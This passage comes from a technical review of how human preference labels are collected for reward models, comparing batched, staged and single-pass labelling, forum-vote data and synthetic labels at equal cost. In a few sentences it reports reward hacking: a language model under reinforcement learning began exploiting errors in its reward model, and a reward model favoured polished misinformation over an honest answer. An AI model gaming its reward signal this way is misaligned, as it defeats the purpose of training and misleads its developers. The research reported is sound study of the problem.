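The online version's advantage on summaries is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs. The online model with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts. More data is unlikely to have made the model that much worse, so chance could also explain much of the online version's lead.

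Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided against online collection for future work. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process, and they could often find the cause only by switching back to offline training. Quality control was also harder, because by the time they identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. They recommended collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check them before training.

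A staged pipeline takes time because it can't filter a pair by agreement until several people have judged it. Human labels were still usually collected in batches in late 2025, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025). When a method needs quick judgments on newly chosen pairs, developers use reward models instead, because collecting human labels online is expensive.

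Fresh pairs could reduce the number of labels needed. In *LIONs* (2024), DPO on 10,000 existing pairs followed by 10,000 fresh ones performed about as well as DPO on 100,000 existing pairs. If the same held for human labels, a team labelling 10,000 pairs a week would need two weeks instead of ten. But models labelled the fresh pairs, and the larger dataset was not hard to match, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 existing pairs had raised the score on a chat benchmark by only 2.2 points.

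### Ways to shorten the wait

The most obvious remedy is to overlap batches, so that models prepare one while people review another. If the developer splits the 54,000 reviews into six equal batches and the time for each step shrinks in proportion, the total falls from 8.4 weeks to 5.9, nearly all of it spent on review. The first 5,000 usable pairs arrive after 1.4 weeks. If the developer generates each batch's answers just before that batch is reviewed, the answers are little more than a week old on delivery.

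When batches overlap, a check of the first batch may reveal a faulty rule that people are already using to review the second. Overlapping also works poorly for an iterative pipeline like Skywork's.

A developer can also use partly filtered data before the pipeline finishes. In the example, the 54,000 pairs with GPT-4's labels are ready after two weeks, more than six weeks before the human-reviewed set. Hu and colleagues' reward models were only about one percentage point less accurate when trained on such pairs. The developer could therefore start with GPT-4's labels and replace them as the human ones arrive. This would also test the training setup early. Lambert considers that essential because data that doesn't fit into an existing training pipeline often goes stale before anyone can use it.

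Open datasets are available even sooner. Meta used them to train its first Llama 2 reward models while its own annotation was under way. It later kept them in the training mixture because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Hu and colleagues also used about 300,000 open-source pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues propose getting more out of old pairs by giving greater weight to those that the current model would be likely to write:

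weight = [P_new(chosen) × P_new(rejected)] / [P_old(chosen) × P_old(rejected)]

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the old and current models give to an answer. If the current model is three times as likely as the old model to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much. The method needs no new labels. With a reward model in place of human judges, it raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

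Most of that gain may come from letting the language model move further from its starting point, which the method does by measuring distance from the model's latest version instead of the original. In a separate test with one training run per version of the method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights varied so widely that the team raised them to the power of 0.001, which reduces a weight of a million to about 1.01.

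Having a reward model label the new answers is a poor substitute for waiting for human labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested this with image generators. Without updates, the correlation between the automatic scorer and outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Updating the scorer on its own labels restored the correlation to 0.50 the first time but only to 0.19 the fourth time.

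Developers can instead limit how much the language model changes before new human labels arrive. One version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model, but users engaged with it less deeply. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that they had trained the model beyond the range where its reward model was reliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

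Hu and colleagues' advice to save the staged pipeline for late tuning makes sense if the model changes more slowly by then, because the pairs go out of date more slowly. Whether their advice about narrow domains makes sense depends on who does the labelling. At 10,000 reviews a week, a project that needs only 3,000 usable pairs could finish its reviews in about half a week. If the domain requires specialists who can manage only 500 reviews a week in total, the same project would take nearly 11 weeks.

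## What single-pass labelling achieves and how it compares at equal cost

Several of the first language models trained with RLHF learned mostly from comparisons that people labelled only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta collected data this way in 2022 and 2023 and kept nearly all of it. The companies have probably changed their methods since, but their papers show what single-pass labelling can achieve.

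### Three early collections

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that measured how well candidates handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. To save money, the team collected only one label for most comparisons. Filtering the prompts took little effort. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information and kept at most 200 prompts per user.

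The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. A contractor who mistakenly puts the worst of nine answers first creates eight wrong pairs. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so one ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could hold. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Training on all of a prompt's pairs in a single step solved the overfitting.

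In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic deliberately chose volume, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value for money as a smaller dataset with more checking. They selected crowdworkers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, rather than selecting by label quality, on the theory that such people would also be better judges. At first, about 20 people supplied 80% of the data.

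The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. It filtered the labels only by dropping comparisons where the crowdworker had chosen the weakest available preference.

Meta's collection for *Llama 2* was larger still, at over a million comparisons. Its weekly batches grew as Meta hired more annotators and the existing ones got faster. But as the language model's answers improved, annotators increasingly found the two answers in a comparison almost equally good.

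This makes single labels less informative over time. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied error rates of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. At those rates, if the share of slight preferences rose from 30% to 60%, the average label would carry about a quarter less information, and a single-pass project would need about a third more labels to collect the same amount.

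### What reward models learned from single labels

InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group that had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3%. Screening did not visibly raise agreement, although it may have made the contractors better at spotting harmful answers.

The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on, about as accurate as another contractor would have been. They were 69.6% accurate for contractors whose labels the team had left out of training, so most of what the models had learned was common to the whole group.

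Anthropic's crowdworkers did worse, at least by the researchers' standards. They agreed with the researchers on 63% of about 320 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Some later papers, including the one by Banerjee and colleagues, present this figure as agreement between annotators. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This can happen because a reward model averages over many labels, so independent mistakes partly cancel out.

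Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled. Going from 80,000 to 160,000 comparisons therefore helped about as much as going from 40,000 to 80,000, but took twice as many new labels.

More data did not correct mistakes that the crowdworkers shared. They were not expected to check facts thoroughly, and they often preferred answers with broken links. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the average person. But in all of its most confident errors, it preferred polished misinformation to an honest "I don't know".

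Further weaknesses appeared during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. The reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training scored the language model's responses higher than the other did, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit errors in that reward model.

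*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a rare test, with real annotators, of whether several labels per pair are better than one. The annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched them 77% of the time.

A majority vote of three matched the researchers 77% of the time, which suggests that mistakes are spread evenly across pairs rather than concentrated in the hard ones. If every label were equally likely to be wrong, and the researchers erred as often as the annotators, the figure should be about 78%. If people guessed on the hard pairs and were always right on the rest, extra votes would not help, and the figure would stay at 72%. If mistakes are spread evenly, single labels on more pairs are the better use of the same effort,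 provided that new pairs take little work to prepare.

### Human rating at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI still pays people to judge answers, but the task has become more elaborate. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each one, the contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of answers. A model first filters out personal information, though OpenAI acknowledges that it misses some. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

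Reviewers who read ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly paid over $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. One reviewer described the work as "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy.

If a contractor misunderstands the request, a checker could see this from the written summary and discard the rating without judging the answers again. A plain comparison would hide the error. However, the extra step takes time. At $50 an hour, a five-minute task would cost about $4.20. Four answers with four different ratings would yield six pairs at about $0.70 each, although the pairs would share answers, as those from InstructGPT's rankings do.

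### Getting more from each label

Asking how strongly someone prefers an answer adds only a click to the task. Meta's annotators chose among four degrees of preference. As the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts, Meta used these to make the reward model give more widely separated scores to answers that differed more. It added a margin *m* to the loss, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

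loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The margin therefore makes training push the two scores further apart.

A fixed margin assumes that "much better" means the same to everyone. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid this assumption by using only the order of the strengths, and only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. For two comparisons with score gaps s₁ and s₂, where the annotator's first preference was the stronger one, the loss is

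loss = −log[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] − log σ(s₂)

If the reward model's gaps are 2.0 for the strong preference and 0.5 for the weak one, the new method's loss is 0.78. If the gaps are swapped, it rises to 1.93. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss totals 0.60 in both cases because it depends on whether and by how much each chosen answer is ahead, but not on which preference was stronger. For a group with one comparison, the two losses are the same.

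Kaufmann and colleagues tried three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, and the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final score of ordinary training. Using the strength that annotators stated added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times did poorly.

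A single-pass project therefore cannot get the large gain, because it has no agreement between annotators to measure. Neither of the signals that come with a single label gave a clear benefit. Response times might still work where annotators only have to choose an answer. In MultiPref they also had to rate and justify their choices, so a long response time did not necessarily mean a difficult decision. In simulations where response times did reflect preference strength, the response-time method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

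### Fifteen million forum preferences

The strongest case for volume comes from data that nobody was paid to label. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen answer. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once.

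These are not single labels in the strict sense, since a net vote can combine the opinions of many readers. But they show what happens when the supply of pairs is almost unlimited. The benefit of more data depended on the test:

| Type of test | What the reward model had to do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that contained errors or missed the point | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
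| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, code and similar subjects | Consistent improvement only for the largest model, none for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of people or GPT-4 | Improvement soon stopped, and some results got worse |

WorldPM attributes part of this pattern to style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first. The model had started with a simple rule that favoured length, and it needed many counterexamples to learn a better one. Because this bias came from the model and not from the labels, more data could correct it.

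A reward model that has stopped favouring length will disagree more often with judges who still favour it, which could explain the poor subjective results. When the team adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the mid-sized one on most of the subjective tests. But more training data still did not help, so style can't fully explain the results.

A large volume of data also worked only when it came from the right source. Before choosing StackExchange, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the human preference part of PPE, which contains real users' choices between chatbot answers. The table also includes ArmoRM, an existing reward model, for comparison.

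| Training data | RewardBench | Human preferences (PPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.2% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 55.1% |
| StackExchange | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| ArmoRM's own data | 89.8% | 60.2% |

With the same number of pairs, the choice of forum changed the RewardBench score by 15 points. Picking one forum and rejecting two is a form of filtering that takes little effort, because it needs only one test per source instead of a judgement on every pair. This filtering may also explain why these data helped while Skywork's 12 million unchecked pairs from mixed sources did not.

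The forum data were most useful as preparation for a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, with and without the forum training:

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Human preferences (PPE), without and with forum training | Code (RM-Bench), without and with forum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% → 66.7% | 60.8% → 69.3% |
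| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 67.3% → 70.2% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 72.2% → 73.5% |

Without forum training, the RLHFlow data beat HelpSteer2 by 3.4 points on human preferences with more than 100 times as many pairs, or about half a point per doubling of the data. Its lead on code was 11.4 points, but HelpSteer2's makers had removed prompts that contained code. Forum training closed more than half of the gap on human preferences, so a developer with a small, carefully labelled dataset can get some of the benefit of more data without paying for more labels.

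The reward models also differed little when the team used them to choose the best of 64 answers. Without forum training, the HelpSteer2 version scored 88.5 on Arena Hard and the RLHFlow version 90.4. However, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and RLHFlow also includes data generated with GPT-4. The comparison therefore does not show what 800,000 single human labels would have achieved.

### One base model, four datasets

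Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on HelpSteer2 and on three older human-labelled datasets. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. It lists the benchmark's older preference sets separately because the overall score excludes them.

| Training data | Overall | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older preference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
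| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 67.7% |

HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs, with at least three annotators per answer, but it beat Anthropic's much larger HH-RLHF by 15 points and HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, by 23. At first sight, these results are strong evidence for a staged pipeline.

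HelpSteer2 has about a sixteenth as many pairs as Anthropic's data, but the amounts of human work were closer. HelpSteer2 kept three ratings for each of 21,362 answers, or about 64,000 ratings, and discarded about as many, for a total of roughly 128,000 ratings with five scores each. Anthropic's data took 162,000 choices between two answers, and its crowdworkers also had to write their side of the conversation. HelpSteer2 may still have used less labour.

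The datasets also differ in much more than their filtering. HelpSteer's answers all came from one older model and averaged 497 characters, while HelpSteer2's came from newer models and human writers and averaged 1,493. HelpSteer's prompts were all business tasks, such as summarising a document, which could explain its low scores on safety and reasoning. Most of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

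The labels also differ in format, since HelpSteer2 has separate scores for helpfulness, verbosity and three other attributes, while HH-RLHF records only which answer the annotator preferred. Wang and colleagues credit part of their result to these scores, because a reward model that predicts verbosity separately is less likely to reward an answer just for being long. If they are right, a single-pass project could get the same benefit by asking each annotator for more detailed labels.

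HelpSteer2-Preference, by the same team, reports a much smaller effect from changing only the filters. Restoring the disputed pairs and outlying labels lowered the RewardBench score by 1.4 points. That experiment did not test single labels, but it suggests that filtering by agreement explains only a small part of the 15-point and 23-point leads.

RewardBench is also a problem, because HelpSteer2's whole advantage came from hard chat, safety and reasoning, where the wrong answer often contains a specific flaw. HelpSteer2 tied for last on ordinary chat and came last on the older preference sets. HH-RLHF came first on those older sets, partly because some of the test pairs come from Anthropic's own collection.

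The forum experiment shows the same weakness more clearly. ArmoRM and the reward model trained on Quora predicted people's choices equally well, although their RewardBench scores were 21 points apart. The model trained on Reddit scored 8 points higher than the Quora model on RewardBench but 5 points lower on human preferences. A high RewardBench score is good evidence that a reward model can spot errors, but poor evidence that it can predict which of two acceptable answers people will like. A higher score also need not lead to better reinforcement learning, as Malik and colleagues found with the benchmark's successor.

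### Human and synthetic pairs on a fixed budget

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost rather than at equal numbers of pairs. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on crowdworker pay in a 2022 project where people tried to provoke harmful answers. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the prompts and answers, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the better answer. Synthetic pairs cost about 1 cent each for general conversations and 2 cents for summaries. For general conversations, $100 would therefore buy 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

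The team trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. Another model judged how often the trained models' answers beat a reference answer. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, models trained on synthetic data did at least as well as those trained on data from any human source.

Human data matched or beat synthetic data only on general conversations, and only with a much larger budget. With 10,000 pairs, costing $13,000, HelpSteer3-Preference beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data gave worse results for all three models. The gains from synthetic data stopped at a small budget, however. Olmo's win rate on conversations fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000.

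Training on very small human-labelled datasets could make the model worse. Qwen's summaries won 41% of comparisons before any training but only 20% after training on 230 pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to return to the starting level. Projects whose filters leave only a few hundred pairs may have the same problem, at least if they train the language model directly on those pairs.

Mixing human and synthetic data did not combine their strengths. The team split $13,000 in several ways, with 95% to 99% going to human labels. For Llama's summaries, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, below the 59% for human data alone and the 72% for synthetic data alone. Even 5% of the budget bought more synthetic pairs than the rest bought human ones. The experiment did not test the approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where a small set of human labels guides the machine labelling.

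The study is less informative about filtering, because Banerjee and colleagues assume the same price for every human-labelled pair. At $1.30 per judgement, 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, with at least three judgements each, would cost at least $39,000 instead of $13,000, without counting discarded pairs or the higher pay of specialists. They checked whether their conclusions held at other prices, but only between $1.00 and $1.60.

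HelpSteer3-Preference did better than HH-RLHF for the same number of pairs, even though the test prompts for conversations came from HH-RLHF. A comparison at equal labour, however, would set 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF against about 3,300 from HelpSteer3-Preference.

The synthetic pairs came from a staged pipeline run by models. For general conversations, filters removed about half of the 214,528 pairs that the Llama model had written, and the Qwen model then judged each remaining pair 32 times. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 total. Judging each pair once would have cut the cost per pair from about 1 cent to a twentieth of a cent. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair matched the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label. The experiment did not test whether the other 31 votes were worth their cost.

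The results may also not carry over to reward models, because the language models were trained to imitate the chosen answers. Training on Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. A language model that imitates the better of two poor comments learns to write poor comments, but a reward model can still learn from the pair if the ranking is correct. Imitation is probably not the only reason for the decline, since Reddit was also the weakest forum for predicting human preferences in the WorldPM experiment.

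### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares staged and single-pass labelling with the same prompts, the same answers and the same amount of human work. A direct test could start from one large pool of pairs, assign them at random to four versions, and give each version 30,000 judgements by the same group of annotators:

| Version | Pairs before the model filter | Pairs that people judge | Judgements per pair |
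|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 |
| Pre-label filter only | 75,000 | 30,000 | 1 |
| Repeated labels and post-label filter only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Both filters | 25,000 | 10,000 | 3 |

Comparing the first two versions would show what the model filter adds when people label each pair once, and comparing the last two would show what it adds when they label each pair three times. The test pairs should come from the unfiltered pool, and people outside the project should check their labels. Otherwise the test could favour whichever version used the same filter as the test pairs or reflected the same annotators' habits.

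The difference in accuracy may be small. With 73% agreement between annotators and mistakes spread evenly, 10,000 pairs with three labels each carry 54% as much information as 30,000 pairs with one. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate for summaries that accuracy rises by about 1.1 points each time the data doubles. At that rate, the single pass would lead by about 1 point before any filtering. Detecting that lead would take more than 10,000 test pairs and several training runs of each version.

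Researchers could test part of this comparison without collecting new labels, because MultiPref includes four annotators' individual choices for each pair. They could train one reward model on a single random label for each of 4,000 pairs, and another on all four labels for each of 1,000 pairs. This would not test the pre-label filter, and the result might not hold for larger datasets, because earlier research on repeated labelling found that extra labels help most when the budget is small.
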